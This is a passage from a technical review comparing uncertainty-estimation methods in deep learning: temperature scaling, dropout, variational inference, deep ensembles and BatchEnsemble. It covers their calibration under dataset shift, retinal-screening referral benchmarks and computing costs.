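| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.366 | 0.552 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 0.512 | 7.479 |

Temperature scaling made the plain network worse on all three measures, at the median and both quartiles. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, so that the fitted T was below 1.

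The ensemble had the best Brier score and NLL in the table, but its ECE was no better than the plain network's. Dropout had the lowest ECE, and it had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

About 25% of the examples are clicks. Always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give an ECE of about zero, a Brier score of about 0.375 and an NLL of about 0.56. At the median level of shift, only the ensemble beat this constant prediction on both proper scores, and only narrowly. The scores for variational inference did not change with the shift and were about what a network would get by always predicting "no click" with near certainty.

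Ensembles also did best on the newsgroup posts, where temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty on unfamiliar topics. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### What each method costs

Ovadia and colleagues also compare how much computation and storage the methods need. In their formulas, m is the computation or storage for the whole network, d is the amount for its last layer, and k is the number of samples or ensemble members. The last column here is a worked example with m = 100, d = 1 and k = 10.

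| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage | Example: computation / storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | m | m | 100 / 100 |
| Temperature scaling | m | m | 100 / 100 |
| Last-layer dropout | m + d(k − 1) | m | 109 / 100 |
| Last-layer variational inference | m + d(k − 1) | m + d | 109 / 101 |
| Dropout | mk | m | 1,000 / 100 |
| Variational inference | mk | 2m | 1,000 / 200 |
| Ensemble | mk | mk | 1,000 / 1,000 |

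Fitting the temperature also takes one run of the network over the validation set. Last-layer methods take little compute because the network computes everything up to the last layer once and repeats only the final step. This probably also explains their weak results, because if corrupted inputs produce misleading features in the earlier layers, every sample uses those same features.

For the same k, full dropout and an ensemble differ only in storage. The original table uses the same formulas for training, which overstates the compute dropout needs, because dropout trains only one network.

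The benchmark did not use the same k for both methods, however. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, dropout averaged 128 samples and the ensemble had ten members, so dropout used nearly 13 times as much computation per prediction and still did worse on most measures. Both methods could have used much less computation. On CIFAR-10, gains from extra dropout samples diminished beyond five. Five ensemble members gave most of the benefit, although ensembles continued to improve slightly up to 50. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger, the researchers also tested single networks with twice as many filters, which did no better at medium or strong corruption.

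In 2019, the evidence favoured a five-member ensemble for anyone with enough compute to train and run five networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration on images with almost no extra computation, but users needed to check it on each new kind of data.

### Temperature scaling on pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and receive only a little task-specific training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks as starting points for classifying satellite and aerial images: eight geospatial foundation models, seven networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one untrained baseline. The researchers froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its output, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths.

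The geospatial models had an average ECE of 0.034 on clean images and 0.400 at the middle cloud level. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, barely changed the ECE at that cloud level, which was then 0.403. For the networks pretrained on photographs, it increased the ECE from 0.241 to 0.251. By contrast, in Google's 2019 benchmark, temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on corrupted photographs.

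The averages include both increases and decreases in ECE. Under the same cloud, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a geospatial model, by 0.066 from 0.59. It raised the ECE of Swin-Tiny, a network pretrained on photographs, by 0.069 from 0.09. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of the 16 models under cloud.

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) report a similar contrast in *TrustMix*. At the strongest level of corruption, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a conventional image network on CIFAR-100 from 0.288 to 0.225. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reduced the clean ECE from 0.058 to 0.034 but raised the corrupted ECE from 0.028 to 0.101. The likely explanation is that the transformer was underconfident on clean images and that corruption lowered its accuracy to about the level of its confidence. A T below 1 would then have raised its confidence above its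 accuracy on the corrupted images.

Their own method, TrustMix, also needs only clean validation data. It measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data and shifts the prediction towards a vaguer default as the distance grows. On the corrupted ImageNet images, the transformer's ECE was 0.021 with TrustMix. Its NLL was 3.28, compared with 3.25 without correction, so the better calibration did not improve the predictions overall.

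A temperature can work well if the data used to fit it resemble the new data. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about chest X-rays, used images from a different source than the training data and set aside 129 of its 861 test questions to fit the temperature. ECE on the rest was 3.6%, compared with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1% to 12.9% without temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature this way requires labelled examples from the new setting, which the 2019 benchmark withheld by design.

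Adding unrelated images when fitting the temperature can also improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. They added photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the calibration set. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted data in every task, even for medical images, but often worsened it on unshifted data.

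Ovadia and colleagues also found in 2019 that better calibration on clean data does not usually mean better calibration under shift, and this finding has held up well. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by ECE on clean data and again by ECE at the middle cloud level. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

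### Ensembles that share a pretrained network

Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five, with much weaker results than in the 2019 benchmark. At the middle cloud level, the ensembles lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 pretrained networks, but the average reduction across all 15 was only 0.024. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE under light and medium cloud but raised it under the heaviest cloud.

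The five members of each of these ensembles are linear classifiers on top of one frozen network, so they all receive the same features, whereas the 2019 ensembles combined separately trained networks. In the 2019 benchmark's terms, this is a last-layer method, and its modest benefit agrees with the earlier results for such methods. It does not show that ensembles of separately trained networks have stopped working.

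Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three separately trained classifiers, often with different designs, were still better calibrated under real shifts than the individual models, whichever correction they applied. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than calibrating the finished ensemble. The texture images that helped single models often made ensembles worse.

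Separate training does not always help, however. In the chest X-ray study, the ensemble members started from the same model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their accuracy on the new images ranged from 52% to 92%, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single model.

When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, the ECE under heavy cloud fell further, by roughly half, but the ECE on clean data tripled from about 0.036 to 0.108.

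### Language models on new question sets

In language models, further training can damage calibration even before any shift occurs. These models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), but step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can both harm it. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed the same pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. As they trained Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

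Their method, EUA-Cal, saves an early version of the model and penalises later versions for moving too far from its predictions and from the class structure of its features. To test it under shift, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. Where available, results for models fine-tuned on the same set as the test questions are included in the table for comparison.

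| Test questions | ECE of ordinary fine-tuning: same set / ARC-Easy | ECE of EUA-Cal: same set / ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 17.24% / 18.25% | 3.60% / 9.25% |
| SciQ | 6.42% / 6.72% | 2.19% / 2.50% |
| CommonsenseQA | – / 25.42% | – / 12.48% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model was about as badly calibrated on ARC-Challenge whether it was trained on ARC-Challenge or ARC-Easy, so its high error there comes mostly from the difficulty of the questions, not the change of dataset. Shift matters more for EUA-Cal, whose ECE on ARC-Challenge was 2.6 times as high after training on ARC-Easy as after training on ARC-Challenge, though still only half that of ordinary fine-tuning. As with temperature scaling, part of the correction was specific to the data used to make it.

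The shift experiment included neither temperature scaling nor a full ensemble, so it cannot confirm or overturn the 2019 ranking. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares temperature scaling with dropout on a language model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. On new questions from the same set, the ECE was 7.2% with temperature scaling and 8.8% with dropout. On law questions, it was 22.7% with temperature scaling and 34.2% with dropout. Temperature scaling also did better on the other five shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite order on corrupted photographs.

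## Diabetic retinopathy screening: whether rankings from small datasets carry over

If dropout and temperature scaling rank differently on different data, a ranking from small regression datasets may not hold elsewhere either. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) argued that such rankings mislead people choosing a method for practical use, and proposed a test based on photographs of the retina. A network checks each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor.

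### Scoring a model by referral

A referral test, also called selective prediction, applies the sparsification described earlier to diagnosis. The researcher refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor and measures the model's accuracy on the rest. As more cases are referred, accuracy rises if the model tends to be more uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, whereas it stays flat if the referrals are random.

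Referral tests the order of the uncertainties, not the stated probabilities. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 cases and gets 80 right.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 57 |
| 97% | 20 | 13 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 |

The model is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.8% and an ECE of 0.178. But if the 20 cases at 95% confidence are referred to a doctor, the model is right on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%. If the cases at 97% are referred too, it is right on 57 of the remaining 60, or 95%. Another model could assign 80% confidence to every case and be right on 80 of the 100. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores couldn't be used to choose which cases to refer, so its accuracy on the remaining cases would stay at about 80% however many the doctor took.

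Filos and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, entropy depends only on how close the probability of disease is to 50%. Temperature scaling does not change which cases are closest to 50%, so it cannot improve a single network's referrals.

### The 2019 comparison

The training data were 35,126 photographs from a Kaggle competition, and the main test set had 53,576 more. Specialists had graded each image from 0 (healthy) to 4. The networks had to separate grades 2 to 4, which threaten sight, from grades 0 and 1. Filos and colleagues tested the methods under shift on the APTOS dataset, which was collected in India from different patients and with different cameras.

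All the networks had about 2.5 million parameters. Mean-field variational inference uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the parameters, so its network had fewer channels. The researchers trained nine models per method. The "errors referred" columns below, calculated from the accuracies, give the share of a model's mistakes that were referred to the doctor when half the cases were.

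| Method | Kaggle accuracy: all cases / half kept | Errors referred | APTOS accuracy: all cases / half kept | Errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.2% / 86.1% | 56% | 76.5% / 77.5% | 52% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% / 88.1% | 62% | 77.2% / 81.1% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% / 89.9% | 67% | 78.8% / 84.3% | 63% |
| Dropout | 84.5% / 91.3% | 72% | 78.6% / 84.1% | 63% |
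| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% / 92.4% | 74% | 79.4% / 87.1% | 69% |

When no images were referred, the methods were almost equally accurate on the Kaggle data, so the differences between them when half the images were referred come mainly from their uncertainty estimates. The plain network and dropout used the same trained weights, so dropout's advantage came entirely from averaging 100 random passes per image, which took about 100 times as much computation per prediction.

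Because 81% of the Kaggle test images are healthy, a model that labelled every image healthy would be nearly as accurate as these networks. Filos and colleagues therefore also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. With half the Kaggle images kept, the AUC was 87.8% for dropout and 86.6% for mean-field variational inference, each with a standard error of 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On APTOS, dropout scored 79.9% and mean-field variational inference 77.8%, a difference many times its standard error.

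### The case against relying on UCI data

Filos and colleagues objected that researchers had come to judge progress in Bayesian deep learning by results on the UCI tables. The nine tables they discuss have between 4 and 16 inputs, and the usual network has one layer of 50 hidden units. Deep learning, however, has succeeded mostly on large datasets with many inputs. Researchers who can publish only by doing well on the tables have little reason to work on methods that scale.

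The main example Filos and colleagues used came from *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), which ranked 16 models by log-likelihood on the ten datasets of the 2015 protocol. Mean-field variational inference had an average rank of 7.50, HMC 8.80 and dropout 12.10, where lower is better. Filos and colleagues describe dropout as second to last, yet it gave better referrals than mean-field variational inference on retinal images. HMC could not have run on the images. Tuning it took Bui and colleagues three days even on the Protein dataset.

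They suggest that rankings like this one influenced later research. After 2016, several groups developed extensions of mean-field variational inference that required more computation, while fewer worked on dropout and ensembles.

The ranking is weaker evidence against the datasets than it seems. PBP (13.70) and an older form of variational inference (15.10) ranked below dropout, so dropout was not quite second to last. Bui and colleagues also copied dropout's results from Gal and Ghahramani, who trained networks with one hidden layer for 400 passes, while the variational network that ranked 7.50 had two hidden layers. In the 2018 rerun, longer training and better tuning improved dropout considerably on the same tables.

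Filos and colleagues print another set of UCI results, in which dropout instead has a better log-likelihood than mean-field variational inference on seven of the nine datasets, the same order as on the retinal images. Some of these variational results reflect a badly set noise level. On Power Plant, both methods have an RMSE of 4.02, which allows a log-likelihood of about −2.81 if the Gaussian predictive distribution has a constant width, but variational inference scored −7.54 and dropout −2.80. However, dropout also has the lower RMSE on six datasets, and variational inference on only one. The ranking that failed to carry over therefore came from one comparison between unequal networks, and a better-matched comparison on the same small datasets might have predicted the retinal order.

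The retinal study also differs from the UCI tests in too many ways to isolate the effect of dataset size. It uses classification instead of regression and images instead of tables, and it judges methods by referral instead of log-likelihood. Any of these differences could change a ranking. The study covers only one disease and one network design, so it can show that a UCI ranking sometimes fails to carry over, but not how often.

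### Why size matters for variational inference

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the 2019 study's co-authors, gives a better argument for testing on large networks. If each of D weights has an independent Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, a random draw of all the weights lies about σ√D from their mean. This distance is about 45σ for 2,000 weights, which is more weights than a typical UCI network has, and about 2,800σ for 8 million. In a large network, the draws are so far from the mean and from each other that the training signal becomes very noisy, a problem that hardly appears in a small network.

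Farquhar tested this on retinal images, using networks with about 15 million parameters. Standard mean-field variational inference had an AUC of 63.6%, where random guessing would give 50%. With common adjustments that keep the variances small, it reached 93.9%, against 93.0% for dropout. When 30% of cases were referred, the AUCs were 96.4% and 95.1% respectively. The adjusted method therefore beat dropout, although dropout had done better on the same disease in 2019. The adjusted method was slower, taking 16 minutes per pass over the training data against 5.6 for dropout.

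His own method draws the distance from the mean separately, so that the distance does not grow with D. The method reached 94.3% without referral and 96.8% with referral. He warns that wanting it to perform best may have influenced his experiments, and that other researchers found it worse than adjusted variational inference on a different network design.

Farquhar agrees that the field relied too much on UCI data but thinks that abandoning it completely may be a mistake. Most newer benchmarks test image classification, where every wrong diagnosis counts equally if the user sets one fixed penalty for errors. Regression errors can be any size, because a prediction can miss by ten units or ten thousand. He also sees specific reasons to expect many current methods to do worse on regression. He argues that researchers who drop the UCI tables should add other regression problems to their standard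 tests. His argument is sound, and results on the retinal benchmark cannot refute it, because a method that is good at choosing which patients to refer may still give useless intervals for a continuous quantity.

### The 2021 follow-up: severity and country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes the RETINA benchmark, which was posted in 2021 and extends the 2019 study with a network about ten times as large. The benchmark compares six methods, each as a single model and as an ensemble of three, which avoids the common practice of comparing an ensemble of plain networks with a single Bayesian one.

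For the country shift, the models train on the Kaggle images, which the EyePACS screening programme collected in the United States, and are tested on 2,929 APTOS images from India. For the severity shift, they train only on grades 0 to 2 and are tested on 3,524 images of grades 3 and 4. These test images all show disease, so accuracy is the share of severe cases the model detects. In each cell, the first figure is for all cases and the second is with half of them referred.

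| Method | US AUC | Indian AUC | Indian accuracy | Severe cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4% / 91.1% | 92.2% / 80.1% | 86.2% / 87.6% | 74.4% / 93.2% |
| Dropout | 91.4% / 95.3% | 94.0% / 87.4% | 86.8% / 88.1% | 86.4% / 99.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3% / 85.5% | 91.4% / 93.8% | 84.1% / 92.1% | 71.5% / 86.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% / 91.7% | 94.2% / 91.2% | 87.5% / 92.4% | 74.5% / 89.8% |
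| Ensemble of dropout networks | 92.5% / 95.8% | 94.1% / 86.8% | 87.6% / 88.0% | 87.4% / 99.4% |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 85.4% / 86.3% | 93.2% / 94.9% | 87.0% / 93.7% | 73.5% / 87.4% |

No method was best on every test. Dropout and its ensemble did best on the US images and the severe cases, but mean-field variational inference gave much better referrals on the Indian images. With 70% of the Indian cases referred, its AUC was 93.0%, while dropout's had fallen to 65.3%. In the 2019 study, dropout had done better on images from the same Indian dataset. The ranking of two methods on the same medical task can therefore reverse when researchers change the network, the image processing and the tuning.

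Band and colleagues describe most methods' uncertainty on the Indian images as no better than random referral. Judged by accuracy, this is slightly too harsh for dropout. When half the cases were referred, the doctor received 55% of dropout's errors, compared with 50% under random referral and 75% for mean-field variational inference. A hospital that checked only AUC without referral would conclude that the models had transferred well, because every method scored higher on the Indian images than on the US ones.

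Calibration did not predict these results. On the Indian images, mean-field variational inference had a more useful ranking than dropout, even though its probabilities were less accurate (an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for dropout). The worked example showed the same pattern.

Band and colleagues also tried choosing settings on a validation set that included shifted images. For the severity shift, this raised the share of severe cases detected from 74.5% to 83.1% for the deep ensemble and from 86.4% to 87.5% for dropout. The gap shrank from 12 points to about 4, so most of dropout's apparent advantage on severe cases came from how the researchers had chosen the settings. A study needs to state whether its tuning used shifted data, because a user who does not know what shift to expect cannot tune this way.

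The whole project used about 100 days of computation on TPUs and 20 on graphics processors, with at least 32 trials to tune each model. Mean-field variational inference needed TPUs with more memory than most other methods. At prediction time, each Bayesian model averaged five samples, so an ensemble of three dropout networks used 15 passes per image, compared with three for an ensemble of three plain networks. The benchmark uses a similar number of trials and samples for every method, but it does not compare the methods at equal amounts of computation. Band and colleagues published their code, settings and trained models so that others would not have to repeat the tuning.

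### Retinal studies of 2026

Accuracy treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, although a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a contribution from each disease grade. It tests this approach on the same referral task but with different data, 39,970 photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and a third dataset. Because it pools the three sources before splitting them, it does not test the shift between countries.

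*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) counts missed cases. A model trained on APTOS referred 73 of 366 APTOS cases and missed no disease in the rest. On another dataset, DDR, the same model missed 519 diseased cases after referring about 20%, while a Bayesian model developed on DDR missed 72 at the same referral rate. The APTOS model failed on DDR because it ranked the cases badly, and better-calibrated probabilities alone would not fix the ranking.

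*Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, using more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. It covers diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. One of the methods, test-time augmentation, averages predictions over 20 randomly altered copies of each image. The table gives the largest share of cases that a general-purpose vision network could keep with an error rate of at most 5%.

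| Disease | Single-pass confidence | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 43.7% | 60.8% |
| Macular degeneration | 4.7% | 57.3% |

For diabetic retinopathy, no combination of network and method could keep more than 6% of cases at that error rate, and test-time augmentation ranked the errors worse than single-pass confidence did. Results from one eye disease therefore did not carry over to another, even with the same pretrained network.

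When Jebeli and colleagues ranked cases by the standard deviation of the ensemble members' predictions, ensembles did worse than single-pass confidence in all nine combinations of disease and model. This does not contradict the 2019 result, because the five members shared one frozen network, like the satellite-image ensembles described earlier, and standard deviation measures only how much the members disagree. If all five give a patient a 50% chance of disease, the standard deviation is zero and the case stays with the model, whereas ranking by entropy, as in 2019, would send it to the doctor first.

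## Ensembles and cheaper substitutes at equal computing cost

Ensembles of separately trained networks did well in most of the comparisons so far, but they used several times the computation of a single network. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compare ensembles with methods that need less computation. They rate each method by the number of separately trained networks an ensemble would need to do equally well. To build this scale, they trained 1,024 networks on the CIFAR datasets and 50 on ImageNet. Their test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results do not cover shifted data.

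### The deep ensemble equivalent

Suppose a method averages k predictions for each image. Its deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is

DEE(k) = smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL(ensemble of l networks) ≥ CLL(method with k predictions),

where CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, meaning the average test log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Between whole numbers of networks, Ashukha and colleagues interpolate linearly.

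In an invented example, ensembles of one, two and three networks have CLLs of −0.240, −0.200 and −0.180, and dropout with 50 passes has a CLL of −0.190. Dropout's CLL is halfway between those of two and three networks, so its DEE is 2.5. Dropout requires running a network 50 times per image for a result that an ensemble of two or three could match, but only one network has to be trained and stored.

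The lowest possible DEE is 1, so even a method that does worse than a single network gets a 1. On CIFAR-10, for example, a single member of one low-compute kind of ensemble had an error of 7.76%, compared with 5.95% for an ordinary network of the same design, but both have a DEE of 1.

Quality also does not rise in proportion to DEE. On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered the negative CLL from 0.935 to 0.823, but going to 50 lowered it only to 0.788. A method with a DEE of 5 therefore achieves about three quarters of the gain from 50 networks.

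### Why temperature scaling comes first

Without temperature scaling, a ranking by log-likelihood depends partly on which method happened to have a good temperature after training. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set into random halves, fitted the temperature on each half and scored the other, and averaged the results over five splits. This let them avoid holding out any training images.

Temperature scaling changed whether test-time augmentation appeared to help on ImageNet. This augmentation gives each member of an ensemble a differently cropped and flipped copy of the image. With ten networks, it reduced the error from 20.90% to 20.16% but worsened the plain log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, augmentation improved the negative CLL from 0.805 to 0.793 with ten networks and from 0.788 to 0.739 with 50. With five networks, it still worsened the score after scaling, from 0.823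 to 0.855. The unusually strong crops had harmed the ensemble's calibration, and milder ones avoided the problem.

Temperature scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, once every method had a fitted temperature, a single network came close to dropout, variational inference and a third Bayesian method on three of the four network designs.

The CLL suits a user who will calibrate the model anyway and whose new data resemble the old. It gives little information about uncertainty separately from accuracy, because its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 across the methods. A method's DEE therefore largely measures how often its predictions are right.

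### What a hundred predictions are worth

Ashukha and colleagues compared deep ensembles with seven other ways of producing many predictions:

- Snapshot ensembles train one network with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and save the weights at the end of each cycle.
- Cyclical SGLD does the same but adds noise to the updates and saves three sets of weights per cycle.
- Fast geometric ensembling uses much shorter cycles, starting from a trained network.
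- SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training and draws samples from it.
- K-FAC Laplace fits a Gaussian around one trained network, using the curvature of its loss.
- Variational inference and dropout work as described earlier.

The table gives the DEE for three combinations of network and dataset.

| Method | VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 100 predictions | WideResNet on CIFAR-100, 100 predictions | ResNet50 on ImageNet, 50 predictions |
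|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |

The methods fall into three groups. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD do best, probably because their high learning rates lead the network to quite different solutions. Fast geometric ensembling and SWAG stay near one solution but use several points along the training path. Variational inference, K-FAC Laplace and dropout add noise around a single set of weights, and a hundred of their predictions combined perform as well as one to three separately trained networks.

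Some of these scores reflect poor training settings. The snapshot ensemble stopped improving early on ImageNet, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to its learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, it outperformed deep ensembles of the same size. They suspect that the networks in those deep ensembles had stopped training too soon.

Test-time augmentation needs no extra training and performed well against deep ensembles. On ImageNet, one network averaged over 50 altered copies of each image had a negative CLL of 0.805, the same as ten separate networks without augmentation. Ashukha and colleagues describe a single augmented network as close to a deep ensemble of the same size. That is generous when the number of copies is small, since ten altered copies gave 0.851, worse than five networks.

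### Cheap training can make prediction expensive

This comparison fixes the number of predictions per image, so it measures the computation needed to use a model, not to train it. Ashukha and colleagues left training time out of the main results because faster training techniques already existed and would soon make such figures obsolete. An appendix compares training by the number of passes over the training data. On the CIFAR datasets, snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD and fast geometric ensembling matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer passes on average. But they needed many more sets of weights, so prediction took up to 25 times as much computation, and badly chosen settings could cancel the reduction in training.

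For VGG16, each snapshot takes 40 passes over the training data, so 100 snapshots take 4,000. Each separately trained network takes 400, so the 34 networks needed to match the snapshots take about 13,500. The snapshot ensemble needs less than a third as much training but about three times as much computation to run.

### One larger network instead of several

All of these methods aim to match a deep ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single, larger network could replace the ensemble. They accept that an ensemble beats its own members, but claim that a single network of the same accuracy as the ensemble has equally good uncertainty estimates and performs equally well on shifted data.

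Abe and colleagues first tested the usual argument for ensembles, that their members disagree more on unfamiliar images. Much as in the earlier formulas for noise and ignorance, they split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members.

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. In a two-class problem, if two ensemble members give one class probabilities of 90% and 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the variance between members, summed over both classes.

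As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images on which individual members were equally unsure, the variance was nearly the same. The extra variance on shifted images thus came with a loss of confidence that each member already showed on its own.

They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network that had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a newly collected one. The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

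Abe and colleagues tested robustness by measuring, across more than 200 existing networks, how well performance on the original test set predicts performance on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for error, NLL and Brier score. This approach doesn't work for ECE, because a single network's ECE on the original test set hardly predicts its ECE on shifted data. Abe and colleagues used a squared version of the calibration error instead, so their result does not directly apply to the ECE comparisons in Google's 2019 benchmark.

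In that benchmark, networks with twice as many filters did no better at medium or strong corruption. This result and that of Abe and colleagues can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, if doubling the filters does not raise performance to the ensemble's level. Ovadia and colleagues chose the enlargement in advance and measured its effect, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a network because it already performed as well as the ensemble, then looked for remaining differences.

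Abe and colleagues accept that a large network that matches an ensemble can be difficult to train, whereas adding members to an ensemble is simple and reliable, and they leave the choice to the user's budget. Their evidence removes one reason to spend extra computing time on an ensemble, but it does not show that the large network needs less.

### Ensembles that share weights

BatchEnsemble tries to keep the members but avoid most of their storage. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a pattern built from two short vectors:

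Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ).

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights and each member adds 1,024. Four members need about 266,000 parameters in that layer, compared with more than a million for four separate networks. The hardware can also compute all the members together in one batch.

Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using four members or four dropout passes for every method. They averaged the scores over five training runs.

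| Method | Clean images: accuracy / ECE / NLL | Strongest corruption: accuracy / ECE / NLL | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% / 0.034 / 0.237 | 55.8% / 0.323 / 2.545 | 11.17 million | 15 min |
| Dropout | 93.6% / 0.021 / 0.210 | 57.8% / 0.251 / 2.054 | 11.17 million | 18 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% / 0.007 / 0.152 | 57.5% / 0.206 / 1.682 | 44.71 million | 75 min |
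| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% / 0.032 / 0.230 | 54.7% / 0.308 / 2.357 | 11.22 million | 61 min |

BatchEnsemble was barely better calibrated than a single network and took four times as long to train. Training took longer because each batch was repeated four times so that every member could learn from every image. Splitting the batch between members would avoid this, but each member would then see only a quarter of the images in each pass. Dropout offered a better trade-off between calibration and training time here, achieving about 60% of the deep ensemble's reduction in ECE on corrupted images with 18 minutes of training.

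The BatchEnsemble members learned nearly the same function. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, their weights were almost identical and they nearly always gave the same answer. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the original BatchEnsemble study got better results with larger networks and several times as much training, so their own findings may not hold at that scale.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of ten members on five tabular datasets and two time series. BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles and usually beat dropout. The clearest difference appeared on California house prices when the training data excluded the most extreme 5% of values of two important inputs. With the target scaled to lie between 0 and 1, RMSE rose from about 0.10 to 0.54 for a single network and for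 dropout, but only to 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble.

The two ensembles reduced error in different ways. The variance between members was 0.386 for the deep ensemble and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. Adding each ensemble's squared error, as in the earlier formula, gives a typical member error of about 0.65 for the deep ensemble and 0.32 for BatchEnsemble. The deep ensemble's separate networks were each as inaccurate as any single network, but their errors cancelled. In BatchEnsemble, sharing weights seems to have made each member more accurate. Both ensembles also overstated their uncertainty. The deep ensemble's average variance would fit an RMSE of about 0.65, more than three times its actual RMSE.

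Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble fails on images because convolutional networks already reuse weights across the image, which leaves little room for the members to differ. They acknowledge that this does not explain the digit experiment, which used a network without convolutions. The proportion of weights that belong to individual members may also matter. It was about 0.4% in the ResNet-18 but more than 60% in the network for California, which had two layers of 32 units.

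The savings were smaller for the same reason. On California, BatchEnsemble had 3,704 parameters, compared with 1,410 for one network and 14,100 for ten. Blørstad and colleagues also claim shorter training and prediction times, but they publish only parameter counts, which are a poor guide to time, as the 61 minutes in the image study show.

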